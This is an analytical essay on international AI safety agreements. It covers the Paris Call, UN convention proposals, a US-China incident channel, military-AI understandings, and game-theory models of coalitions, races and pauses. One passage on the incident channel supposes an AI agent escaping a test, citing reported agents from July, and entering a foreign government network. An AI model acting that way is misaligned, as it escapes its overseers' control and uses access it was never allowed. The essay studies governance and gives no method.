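Reports differ on who signed it. Global News listed Japan among the first governments to endorse the text. But according to the German agency report *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, leaders from eight countries, including Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, joined Macron, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part, but only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reported that the Canadian prime minister's office listed the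 same six countries, along with ten companies and four civil society groups.

The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere. According to BetaKit, Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. The signatories therefore include some leading American developers but not the government that regulates them. If OpenAI stopped cooperating, Canada or France could complain, but neither could revoke OpenAI's permission to train models in the United States.

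ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives a detailed account of the commitments:

- Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for testing models. It will cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of control.
- They will publish the results that are not sensitive in standard formats and collect them in a public repository.
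- They will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.
- Developers will disclose their models' known capabilities, limits and risks, admit qualified independent evaluators and build ways to interrupt a model's operation.
- Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders, and plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

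These terms include a rough exchange, though it is between companies and governments. Developers accept outside testing and more disclosure, and governments offer them legal certainty. The reported commitments don't make either promise conditional on the other. For example, if France left its liability law unclear for years, Mistral would still be expected to publish its test results.

Outsiders lose very little. Even a developer that has contributed nothing to a public repository can read it. The signatories have promised to strengthen early warnings and can choose whom to warn, so warnings could become a benefit only they receive, but the reported commitments don't restrict them in this way.

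The Paris Call is much more specific than the statement from the AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris* reported that 61 countries, including China and India, signed the earlier statement, which favoured "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, while the United States and Britain did not sign. The drop from 61 governments to six fits the argument that a small group can agree on more, but it isn't strong evidence for it, because far fewer governments took part in the November meeting and the new text remains open for signature.

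### Proposals for a worldwide agreement

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that states should explore a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. According to Garekar, he thought superpower rivalry and the money companies stand to make had made it too late to ask for a halt, but that states could still agree on testing before release and limits on what autonomous systems may do. He also wanted all states, including those without advanced models, to have a stake in the rules. He cited the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as examples of the institutions this might need.

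A framework convention sets general principles and creates a forum, and states add detailed duties later. In the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, for example, governments promised mainly to cooperate on research and monitoring, and two years later they added detailed duties in the Montreal Protocol. An AI convention could likewise admit nearly every state on easy terms, while a smaller group writes a protocol that makes access conditional on testing.

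Governments might never reach the second step, or reach it too late. The UN climate convention, which Garekar gives as a model, dates from 1992. States adopted its first protocol with numerical limits in 1997, but it did not take effect until 2005.

According to Biometric Update, a convention would leave open whether one country would accept another's evaluation of a model and whether an international body could enforce the rules itself. It also reports that Balakrishnan saw distrust between countries as the main obstacle and wanted to begin with comparable testing methods and incident reports. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, has backed his proposal. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration, which urges the General Assembly to open negotiations. They argue that countries without major AI companies are already building AI into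 public services and have no say over its design. Their signatures don't bind their governments, but legislators can press those governments to negotiate.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has set a much shorter timetable. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November, he asked member states to create a multilateral framework with independent and credible oversight by 2027, The Brussels Times reports. The General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to take up the request.

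In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and presented it partly as a way to share AI with developing countries. If such a body offered models or computing power without safety requirements, it could weaken an agreement that offered access in return for tests, because states that disliked the tests could get access through the other body instead.

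The United States opposes governing AI through the UN. President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). His government has preferred its own groups, such as Pax Silica, which concerns AI supply chains. None of the UN proposals contains a benefit that the United States would miss by staying out, and it is hard to see what the other members could offer, since American companies already have the leading models and most of the chips.

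The G20 may be a more practical forum because both the United States and China belong to it. The United States holds the presidency in 2026 and planned a leaders' summit in Miami for December. Britain takes over in 2027, and Stanciuc reports that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a global AI agreement then. But G20 leaders work by consensus, so either country could weaken the text until it asks only for what that country already does.

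### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries with the most compute, have dealt with each other separately. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify a message or what each side would tell the other. In November, Reuters reported that the channel was not yet operational.

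Such a channel could still be valuable. Suppose an American company's agent escaped from a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and entered a Chinese ministry's network. Chinese officials might detect the break-in without knowing whether an American spy agency had ordered it. A quick message from Washington could keep them from retaliating. Beijing would want to send a similar message if a Chinese agent reached an American military network. Each government therefore has a reason to use the channel even if the other has sent nothing lately.

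Each government also has reasons to keep quiet. A warning reveals that a model can break into a protected network and may reveal how. A government could also pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so the recipient has to decide whether to believe the warning. The recipient could check the times and addresses in it against its own network records. A few accurate warnings would make the next one more credible.

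Exchanging warnings strictly one for one would work badly, because American companies run far more compute than Chinese ones and will probably have more incidents to report. An American official who kept a tally might conclude that China was hiding incidents when it simply had fewer of them. Diffuse reciprocity suits the channel better, as long as both sides agree on a minimum, such as reporting within 24 hours any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into a government network.

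#### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in November, in Shenzhen, China. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to involve humans in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the agreement from him. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

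The difference matters because a drone that chooses and attacks a single truck has made a military decision, but few commanders would call the attack a major operation. "Involved" is vague too. It could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that an officer approved the whole mission the day before. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower and clearer agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

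Neither government wants a software error to start a war, so both have a selfish reason to keep humans in charge of the largest decisions. That reason is weaker in fast combat. If China believed that American air defences fired without waiting for an officer, it might fear losing aircraft in the few seconds its own commanders waited. The situation then resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma, with each side automating because it expects the other to. Neither can easily check whether the other has automated, since a missile launched by software looks much like one launched by a person.

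The understanding did not give China any access to American technology. On 16 November, a few days before Bessent spoke, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's use of advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement on human involvement. Keeping the two subjects separate means that a dispute over chips need not end the military understanding, but it also leaves each side with little to withdraw after a breach except its own restraint. If the United States responded to a Chinese breach by letting its own weapons act without human involvement, it would endanger its own soldiers and everyone near them.

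### Do voluntary texts achieve anything?

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents of the Paris Call, but that it has no regulators to follow it up and that voluntary standards have failed before. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French presidency's announcement, which supports his point about the lack of enforcement.

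Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin rights group AlgorithmWatch objected to the Finnish-Norwegian call, warning in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against computer attacks, and to threaten executives with prison or companies with fines in the billions.

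Spielkamp is right that governments shouldn't wait for a treaty before they investigate a break-in. But prosecutors usually act after the harm, and those in Berlin or Washington have little power over a developer in China. A government can also sign the call and still enforce its laws, as Germany could with the EU's AI Act. The objection therefore applies more to leaders who use a declaration as an excuse for delay than to the declaration itself.

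The main reply to Martin-Bariteau is that voluntary texts can produce the common tests and reporting formats that later rules will need. The 2024 Seoul summit offers some precedent. Ten countries and the European Union signed a voluntary statement there on cooperation in AI safety science, and their testing institutes then formed an international network. The Paris Call's signatories now plan to build on that network's work. Technical cooperation can also include governments that disagree about regulation. Japan did not sign in Paris, but Libnanews reported that its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment while stressing that states could oversee models in different ways.

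Whether a voluntary promise is likely to hold depends on what a party would gain by breaking it. OpenAI, for example, rates its models' cyber risk against thresholds that it calls High and Critical. If every developer used its own scale, a government could not easily tell which model was more dangerous. Once most developers report in one format, a developer has little to gain from using a private one, because customers and governments would find its reports harder to use. In Prisoner's Dilemma terms, it then prefers cooperating with the others (CC) to defecting while they cooperate (DC), so it does not have to be forced to cooperate.

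But a company could lose sales or face a delay if it publishes an unwelcome result, such as a finding that its model can help a novice make a pathogen. It may also have a good safety reason to keep the details secret. Since the Paris signatories promised to publish only non-sensitive results, the repository could fill up with reassuring reports while companies kept the alarming ones private. The company again prefers withholding while others publish (DC) to everyone publishing (CC), and a common format wouldn't change that.

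Martin-Bariteau's objection therefore holds for disclosure and restraint, where governments can gain by cheating, but is too sweeping for formats and methods. The government testing institutes could reduce the incentive to withhold sensitive results by sharing them with each other in confidence and on matching terms. An institute that sent its findings on biological risks, for example, would receive the others' findings on the same risks. Those results would then be a club benefit, and a government that kept its own results secret would lose access to the others'.

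## When joining pays for a state

A government invited to join an AI agreement has to compare joining with staying out while other states go ahead. If twenty states require their developers to test models and withhold any that would help terrorists make biological weapons, a twenty-first state that stays out also becomes safer, and its developers save the cost of testing. Economists call this free-riding. If every government stays out for this reason, nobody tests and all are worse off than if all had joined.

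### Barrett's model of self-enforcing agreements

The economist Scott Barrett asked how many states would join an environmental agreement that no court or police force could enforce. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models and found that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. An agreement is self-enforcing if it meets two conditions:

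- Internal stability: no member would do better by leaving.
- External stability: no outsider would do better by joining.

Write M(k) for a member's payoff when there are k members, and O(k) for an outsider's. The conditions are then

M(k) ≥ O(k − 1) and O(k) ≥ M(k + 1).

The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, has published a worked version with ten identical countries that suffer from each other's pollution. Each country's payoff is wQ − cq²/2, where Q is the total cleanup by all ten and q is the country's own. The value of a unit of cleanup to each country is w, and c sets how fast the cost of cleanup rises. Members choose the amount that is best for the group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. With w = 10 and c = 0.25, the results include:

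| Members | Cleanup per member | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A member of a three-country group gets 4,600. If it left the other two, it would still get 4,600, so it has no reason to leave. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so the agreement stops at three members and achieves only about 12% of the gain from full cooperation.

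The agreement stops at three members because the savings from leaving grow faster with group size than the punishment does. When a country leaves a group of k, the remaining members clean up less, which is its punishment. Measured in units of w²/c, the leaver loses 2(k − 1) in benefits and saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs. The saving exceeds the loss when k is above three. This limit does not depend on w, c or the number of countries in the world, so two hundred countries would also produce an agreement of three.

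Under other cost assumptions, the number of members ranges from none to all. But the FAO reports that when many countries share a problem, most of them sign only if full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation. Large agreements therefore tend to be shallow. Repeated dealings can help, as in Keohane's account of reciprocity, though the FAO adds that even endless repetition may not sustain full cooperation. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) later found that the largest number of countries that can sustain full cooperation varies greatly between problems, and can be fewer than three for one and at least 200 for another.

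The countries in Barrett's model are identical, so three out of ten do only a small part of the work. For AI, which states join would matter more than how many, because compute is concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, the United States and China together hold about 82% of the compute acquired since 2022. An agreement between those two could cover most frontier development, at least until other states can build comparable models.

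### Nordhaus's climate club

In Barrett's model, members of an agreement can punish a free-rider only by cutting their own pollution less, which also harms the members. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a trade penalty instead. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff need not match the pollution from making a particular product, because its purpose is to make staying out expensive.

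Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 countries and regions. He combined four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates, from 0% to 10%, and looked for sets of members that no group of countries would want to change.

No region joined without a tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25 a ton, most or all regions joined even at low tariffs, and a 3% tariff was enough to capture all the potential gains. A $50 price needed a tariff of about 5%. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. At medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target because most regions preferred to pay the tariff. Drafters of an AI agreement run the same risk if they require very expensive tests and offer little in return.

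Nordhaus's figures for the United States show how the penalty works. He assumed a $25 carbon price and that all other high-income countries had joined. Without tariffs, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year worse off inside the club than outside. With a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off inside, because it would escape the other members' tariffs and gain from charging its own.

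The model's most serious weakness is probably that outsiders never retaliate against the tariffs. Nordhaus wanted changes to trade law that would permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but large countries would have to accept those changes first. He also had no definite answer to how the club would start.

Another criticism is that the costs fall unevenly. Countries lost out in 12% of the cases Nordhaus examined, mostly those with carbon-intensive economies. South Africa joined in only 45% of the cases with a tariff, compared with 83% for the European Union. Bourany (2024) therefore examines how to design a climate agreement that also takes account of how it redistributes income. In an AI agreement, South Africa's counterpart might be a state with many small developers and no testing institute, because it would find the duties unusually expensive.

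The mechanism also doesn't transfer perfectly to AI. In Nordhaus's model, members profit from small tariffs, so they are willing to impose them. But a state that refuses to sell hosted access to an outsider loses the sale. Its companies will lobby for exceptions, and the outsider may reasonably doubt that the refusal will last.

### An illustrative agreement among ten states

A simple example shows what a benefit reserved for members can do. The numbers are illustrative and don't estimate anything real.

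Ten equal states consider an agreement on testing frontier models. Following the rules costs each member 5. Each member's compliance gives every state, member or not, a benefit of 1 because fewer dangerous models get out. Only members receive hosted access to frontier models, which is worth 0.5k to each of them when there are k members. Access might be worth more in a larger group because the members share more test results and build more services on the same models.

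Without the access, each state would give up 5 to gain 1 from its own compliance, so none would join. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, all ten would get 0, although each would get 10 − 5 = 5 if all complied.

With the access, the state that becomes the kth member gains 1 from its own compliance and 0.5k from access. It joins if

1 + 0.5k ≥ 5, or k ≥ 8.

| Members, counting the state that is deciding | Its payoff if it joins | Its payoff if it stays out | Difference |
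|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.5 | 0 | −3.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 6 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 9 | 8.5 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Joining becomes more attractive here as the group grows, whereas in Barrett's model it becomes less attractive. The eighth state breaks even, and the ninth and tenth gain by joining. A group of ten is stable, but so is a world with no agreement, because a state that went first would give up 5 to gain 1.5. Seven states that complied in the hope of attracting an eighth would each be tempted to leave.

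A participation threshold solves this problem. The agreement's duties could apply only once eight states have ratified it, so a state that ratifies early has no duties while it waits. Ratifying then never leaves a state worse off, whatever the others do. If fewer than seven others ratify, its ratifying changes nothing. If exactly seven others do, its ratifying brings the agreement into force and raises its payoff from 0 to 7. If eight or nine others do, it is still better off inside the agreement than outside.

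The threshold would be much less effective without the access. Eight members would each get 8 − 5 = 3, while the two outsiders would each get 8. Every state would want to be an outsider, and the talks could fail while they all waited for others to join. Access worth 4.5 to the ninth member and 5 to the tenth removes the incentive to stay out.

States must also believe that the threshold is firm. Suppose seven ratify and an eighth holds out. If the seven went ahead anyway, each would get 5.5, which is better than nothing, and the holdout would get 7 without paying for any tests. The holdout would then have little reason to join. The seven can resist the pressure to go ahead by pointing out that a group of seven would probably break up, since each member would gain 0.5 by leaving.

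A fee for leaving could hold such a group together, and any fee above 0.5 would keep all seven in. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* that an exit cost can produce a larger stable group in their model. But a government that doubts the promised access will be slower to join if it has to pay to leave.

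The result is sensitive to the value of access. If access were worth 0.4k, all ten states would have to join before joining was worthwhile. At 0.3k, joining would never be worthwhile, because even the tenth member would give up 5 and get only 4. Negotiators would therefore need to know fairly accurately how much states would give up for access before choosing a threshold.

States aren't equal, and a treaty that takes effect after a set number of ratifications, as the Council of Europe's convention does, can do so without any of the countries that build frontier models. Drafters can prevent this by naming states that must ratify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, does something similar by making the United States and China the first members of its governing council.

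### The state that supplies the access

Suppose one of the ten states, S, supplies the hosted access. S already has the models, so it gains nothing from access. It gains 1 from its own compliance but still gives up 5, so joining leaves it 4 worse off, however many others join.

S can do better by giving access to any state that runs the tests while not running them itself. The other nine still join, because 1 + 4.5 is more than 5. S then gets 9 from their compliance without running any tests, compared with 10 − 5 = 5 if it complied too. The others each get 8.5, compared with 10 if S followed the same rules. They could threaten not to test until S does, but each would lose 8.5 by carrying out the threat, so S might not believe them.

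In reality, the supplier's compliance would probably be worth far more than 1 to the others, since its companies build the most capable models. Exempting it would leave out the developers that matter most, so it needs a reason to join other than access.

The most direct way to get a state to join is to pay it. In the example, each of the other nine could pay S 0.45. S would receive 4.05, just enough to cover its loss of 4, and each payer would be left with 9.55, more than the 9 it would get outside the agreement. S could collect the fee through the price of hosted access.

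Payments can also make an agreement unstable. In an example from Nordhaus, three regions gain 300 together and take 100 each. Two of them can then propose to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can make a similar offer to one of the others, so no division is safe. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by fixing one fee in its text, with lower rates only for poor countries.

S could also join for security, but an agreement adds to its security only if it changes what other states do. If S thought its own tests were worth 5 to it, it would run them without any agreement. *The Coalition*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares an AI agreement to military alliances between rivals who faced a common enemy. The comparison fits if each state believes that dangerous AI threatens it and that it can't remove the threat alone, but fits badly if each mainly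 fears the other.

Rules on rivals may therefore matter most to the supplier. Suppose state R, a rival with its own models, will follow the rules only if S does, and R's compliance is worth v to S. Joining now gives S a benefit of 1 + v and a burden of 5, so it is worthwhile if v is at least 4. In this bargain, S and R each get a limit on a competitor, and S gets no access. To limit a rival, the United States might accept rules that it would never accept for the sake of smaller states.

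### Formal models of AI races and pauses

Several models from 2025 and 2026 examine when a leader and a rival would both hold back.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either race to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in nearly all economically relevant work, or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, uncertainty about who can build it, and the cost of losing control compared with the value of winning safely. The model has four possible outcomes:

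- Both states pause because a catastrophe would cost more than they could hope to win.
- Both race because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, but would otherwise race.
- The leader pauses while the state behind it races, hoping to overtake.

An opt-in agreement would help most when states don't trust each other. A clause that binds neither state until both ratify would remove the danger of going first, although each would still need to check that the other had paused. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also treats the race as a problem of trust, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. If only the leader wants to pause, trust is not enough, and the leader has to offer the other state something. It could offer hosted access to its models, although Roussel and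 colleagues don't include such an offer.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI, and suggests that the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, and if the leading company's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster may end both companies' profits. Each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

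They summarise the danger as a single hazard rate, λ. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of the fastest possible AI progress. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. There are then three ranges:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint from a level start is not an equilibrium, but racing is.
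- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint can both last.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint can last but a permanent race cannot.

In one example, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1, and λ is 0.9. Against a rival that always races, a company slightly ahead would get 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down for a while, so it races. But if each company expects the other to hold back, neither gains by racing. An agreement could matter a great deal here because it can change what each company expects without changing any payoffs.

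Restraint is harder when a company can develop a model in secret for some months before releasing it, because it can build a lead before its rival reacts. In much of the middle range, restraint lasts only if this period of secrecy is short enough. A government considering an agreement would therefore want to learn early what foreign developers had built, and might value pre-release access for that reason alone.

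*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to modelling the decision to join. In its model, two countries choose whether to enter a pause, pay to monitor each other, and respond if one secretly restarts. Both enter only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either gains from cooperation.

In Gan's example, one country starts six months behind the other. It gets about 81% of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so it would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. During a pause, both countries keep adding computing power, so a country that cheats can advance faster. This gives the leader less time to respond, and monitoring must become stricter and more expensive. The pause remains worthwhile for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the pause not worth joining. If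 both countries also commit to matching safety research, the pause lasts 25.5 months.

Gan and Roussel et al. both find that rivals have more trouble holding back when the gap between them is small. But a leader that is far ahead may see no need to bargain. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) likewise suggests that a state's reasons for joining may depend heavily on the gap between the leader and the next state, though it does not model this formally.

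None of the exact figures should guide a negotiation. Gan takes an 18-month period of rapid AI progress and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario, and calls the numbers illustrative. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of researchers, but governments may believe something quite different. In all three formal models, restraint becomes easier to sustain as the danger rises, so a government that thinks the danger is small could use them to defend racing. The models also have only two players, so they can't show whether a third state would accept testing duties in return for access.

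### Can a small group grow, or will it provoke a rival?

Some proposals begin with a few willing states and rely on economic pressure to bring in the rest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls for a coalition of democracies that would admit foreign AI services to its markets only if they met verifiable safety standards. Developers elsewhere would have to improve their safety to keep their customers. On the forum LessWrong, eva b proposes that middle powers use trade restrictions to press others, including the superpowers, to join an agreement against superintelligence, which would not need wide membership at the start.

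Climate economics offers some support for asking less of some members than of others. Iverson (2024) modifies Nordhaus's climate club so that countries outside the core avoid tariffs if they set a carbon price at a fixed fraction of the core members' average. In this model, a core of only the United States and the European Union is stable, and global emission cuts are four and a half times what they would be without cooperation, though still only a third of the most efficient level. An AI agreement could similarly ask more of states with frontier developers than of states that only use the models.

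In the ten-state example, three founding members would not attract a fourth, because it would lose 2 by joining. For growth to begin with the third member, access would have to be worth 4 to that member, but it is worth only 1.5. A group might offer that much if it included the main supplier or a market that developers could not do without. A few states with neither would have to create the benefit first.

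Excluding states also has drawbacks. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has proposed that democracies share advanced chips among themselves and restrict their adversaries' access. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, from the Toda Peace Institute, objects that the risks Amodei describes extend beyond such a coalition's borders. Excluded states might also form their own group and offer models without the testing duties.

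Rival AI agreements could still do good if each required safety tests. In a climate model described in VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, two or three competing treaties among the largest emitters reduce emissions and make people better off. A cut in emissions helps everyone, whichever treaty produced it. Safety tests likewise bring some benefit to states outside the agreement that requires them.

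But the benefit of membership depends on a group's size, so splitting the members reduces it. If the ten states split into two groups of five with separate access, each member would get 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 from membership and pay 5, so both groups would dissolve. If a rival drew away only two states, the other eight would just break even, and the loss of one more would give the rest a reason to leave.

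The case for starting small is therefore strongest where outsiders have no good alternative and can join later on the same terms. A state with no frontier developers might well accept tests in return for hosted access. China can build its own models and supply them to others, so refusing it access is more likely to make it compete than comply. Even an open invitation would not help much if the only reward were access to American models that China does not want to depend on. A matching limit on American developers would give China a better reason to join.

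## Access to chips and models as the reward for joining

The possible rewards differ in who controls them and in how much a supplier can recover after a breach. In the ten-state example, access had a single value, as if every member received the same thing.

| Reward | Who controls it | Can suppliers withhold it from outsiders? | Can they take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip companies and the governments that license exports | Mostly, while few countries make them | Only future deliveries |
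| Rented compute | Cloud companies and their governments | Yes, if the companies check who their customers are | Yes, almost at once |
| Hosted models | Developers and their governments | Yes, though free models reduce the loss | Yes, almost at once |
| Model weights | The developer, until a copy leaves its machines | Yes, until someone leaks, steals or publishes them | No |
| Pre-release testing | The developer | Yes | The access, but not what testers have learned |
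| Revenue or services | The company or treasury that pays | Yes | Only future payments and services |

### What a supplier can take back

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months. Chips already delivered keep working, but a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying, so the seller can always withhold newer chips.

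If global compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a state that could no longer import chips would have about 30% of its former share of the world total after one year and 9% after two. Stopping deliveries could therefore keep a state from training the world's best model. But its old chips could still run any model they ran before, and better algorithms would let them do more, so stopping deliveries would do much less to keep the state from running a stolen model that helps people make weapons.

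Manufacturers might eventually build controls into chips. Belfield mentions features that would verify a chip's location, limit its connections to other chips or accept remote commands. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, calls blocking risky uses in hardware more speculative than other tools. Even if such controls worked, a government might not want to run its hospitals on machines that another government could switch off.

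A supplier can end a rental at once, but how much access that takes back depends on what it rented out. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between direct use of the hardware and ready-made tools for building applications. Direct use is worth more to a state with skilled engineers, but those engineers could train a model on the rented hardware and download its weights, which the state would keep after the rental ended. A state could also seize a foreign company's data centre on its own territory.

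Access to a hosted model is easy to cut off, but most states already have it. According to Dennis and colleagues, in January 2025 OpenAI entirely excluded only seven UN member states from ChatGPT, including China, Russia and Iran. An agreement could use ordinary access as a reward for joining only if outsiders lost it, which would reduce developers' sales. Otherwise, it would have to offer members something better, such as newer models, lower prices or reserved computing power.

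Models with openly published weights also limit the value of hosted access. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that these models were more than six months behind the best closed ones, though only about three months behind in certain capabilities. Hosted access gives a member roughly that much of a head start if it already has enough chips to run an open model. The gap could widen if security agencies stop developers from publishing the weights of their most capable models.

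A poorer state might value model weights more than any other reward, because it could adapt the model to its own languages and keep running it whatever the supplier did. O'Keefe warns that badly designed sharing could let a state leave the agreement and keep the weights or chips.

Testers can often use a developer's own machines, though Belfield notes that they may also need the weights. A member with skilled testers can spend the weeks before release finding and fixing those of its networks that the model can break into. A member without such testers gains little unless the others share their results.

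Dennis and colleagues also describe ways to share the proceeds of AI, including cash transfers, shares in AI companies and a global development fund. Money is less dangerous to share than model weights and more flexible than a subscription, but the supplier's parliament or shareholders must approve the payments every year.

Suppliers and recipients will often want different things from this list. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, advised the US government to support useful AI applications abroad partly because they would reduce other states' demand for their own frontier compute. Suppliers prefer to give benefits they can withdraw, which is the main danger for recipients. Dennis and colleagues point out that a sudden withdrawal could leave a state that has planned around shared benefits more vulnerable than it was before. They also warn against conditions that forbid a state from developing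 competing models or tie it to one company's cloud.

An agreement could reduce the conflict by giving each member something permanent at the start, such as training for engineers or money for power lines. It could then provide hosted access for as long as the member kept up its tests.

### Certifying whole states

Suppose state D has no frontier developers, one large data centre and many companies that use foreign models. The published proposals differ greatly on what it would have to do in return for access.

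Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies. It would work as follows:

1. A group of like-minded states sets up the organization, which writes minimum standards together with national regulators.
2. Each state puts the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the means to enforce them.
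3. The organization examines the law and how reliably the regulator can enforce it, and decides whether to certify the state.
4. Certified states ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to export chips and models to them.
5. After some lead time, a state has to have these trade restrictions in its own law in order to be certified.

The standards might require a licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, an example threshold that Trager and colleagues gave in 2023. A developer would describe its data, training method and hardware in advance, and either the developer or an outside assessor would evaluate the risks. The regulator would check that the training took place on the declared hardware. National regulators would deal with the companies, so developers would have less reason to fear foreign inspectors learning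 their secrets. The scheme would not cover military AI.

Requiring trade restrictions in national law addresses a common weakness of sanctions. Each government normally has to decide each time whether to punish a violator, and would prefer that others bear the burden. Under this proposal, a government that wanted to sell chips to an uncertified state would have to change its law and might lose its certificate. Trager and colleagues admit that the stricter version would be harder to launch. If a state with a large market left, others might follow, and the agreement could collapse or fall back to voluntary restrictions.

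Civil aviation already has a similar arrangement. The US aviation regulator checks whether other countries meet international safety standards. If a country does not, the regulator can bar its airlines from operating in the United States. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. That finding is encouraging, but governments may accept such enforcement mainly where they already expect to comply.

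State D would have to pass a licensing law even if no company in D ever applied for a licence. The organization could monitor D's companies as a service, which would save D much of the expense of building its own expertise. The trade restrictions might be a greater burden on D than the regulation. If its largest trading partner stayed uncertified, D would have to give up AI products from that partner to keep access to everyone else's.

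*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the regime and let their trade policies draw in others. The value of a certificate to D would then depend mostly on which markets and chip suppliers had already joined.

### Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement

O'Keefe takes his title from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the United Nations on sharing nuclear technology. He proposes an agreement, led by the United States and its democratic allies, whose members would regulate frontier AI to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe systems, and keep high-risk models and the means to build them from non-members. An international body would write the standards, and members would put them into national law. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose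 access to frontier hardware and software.

The sharing is meant to compensate states for the burden of the other two commitments. The states that gain most from AI would have to contribute, and recipients would take the lead in deciding what they need. Different recipients might choose subsidised access to models, help with local languages, dedicated computing power or cash. O'Keefe expects the offer would have to be generous, because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

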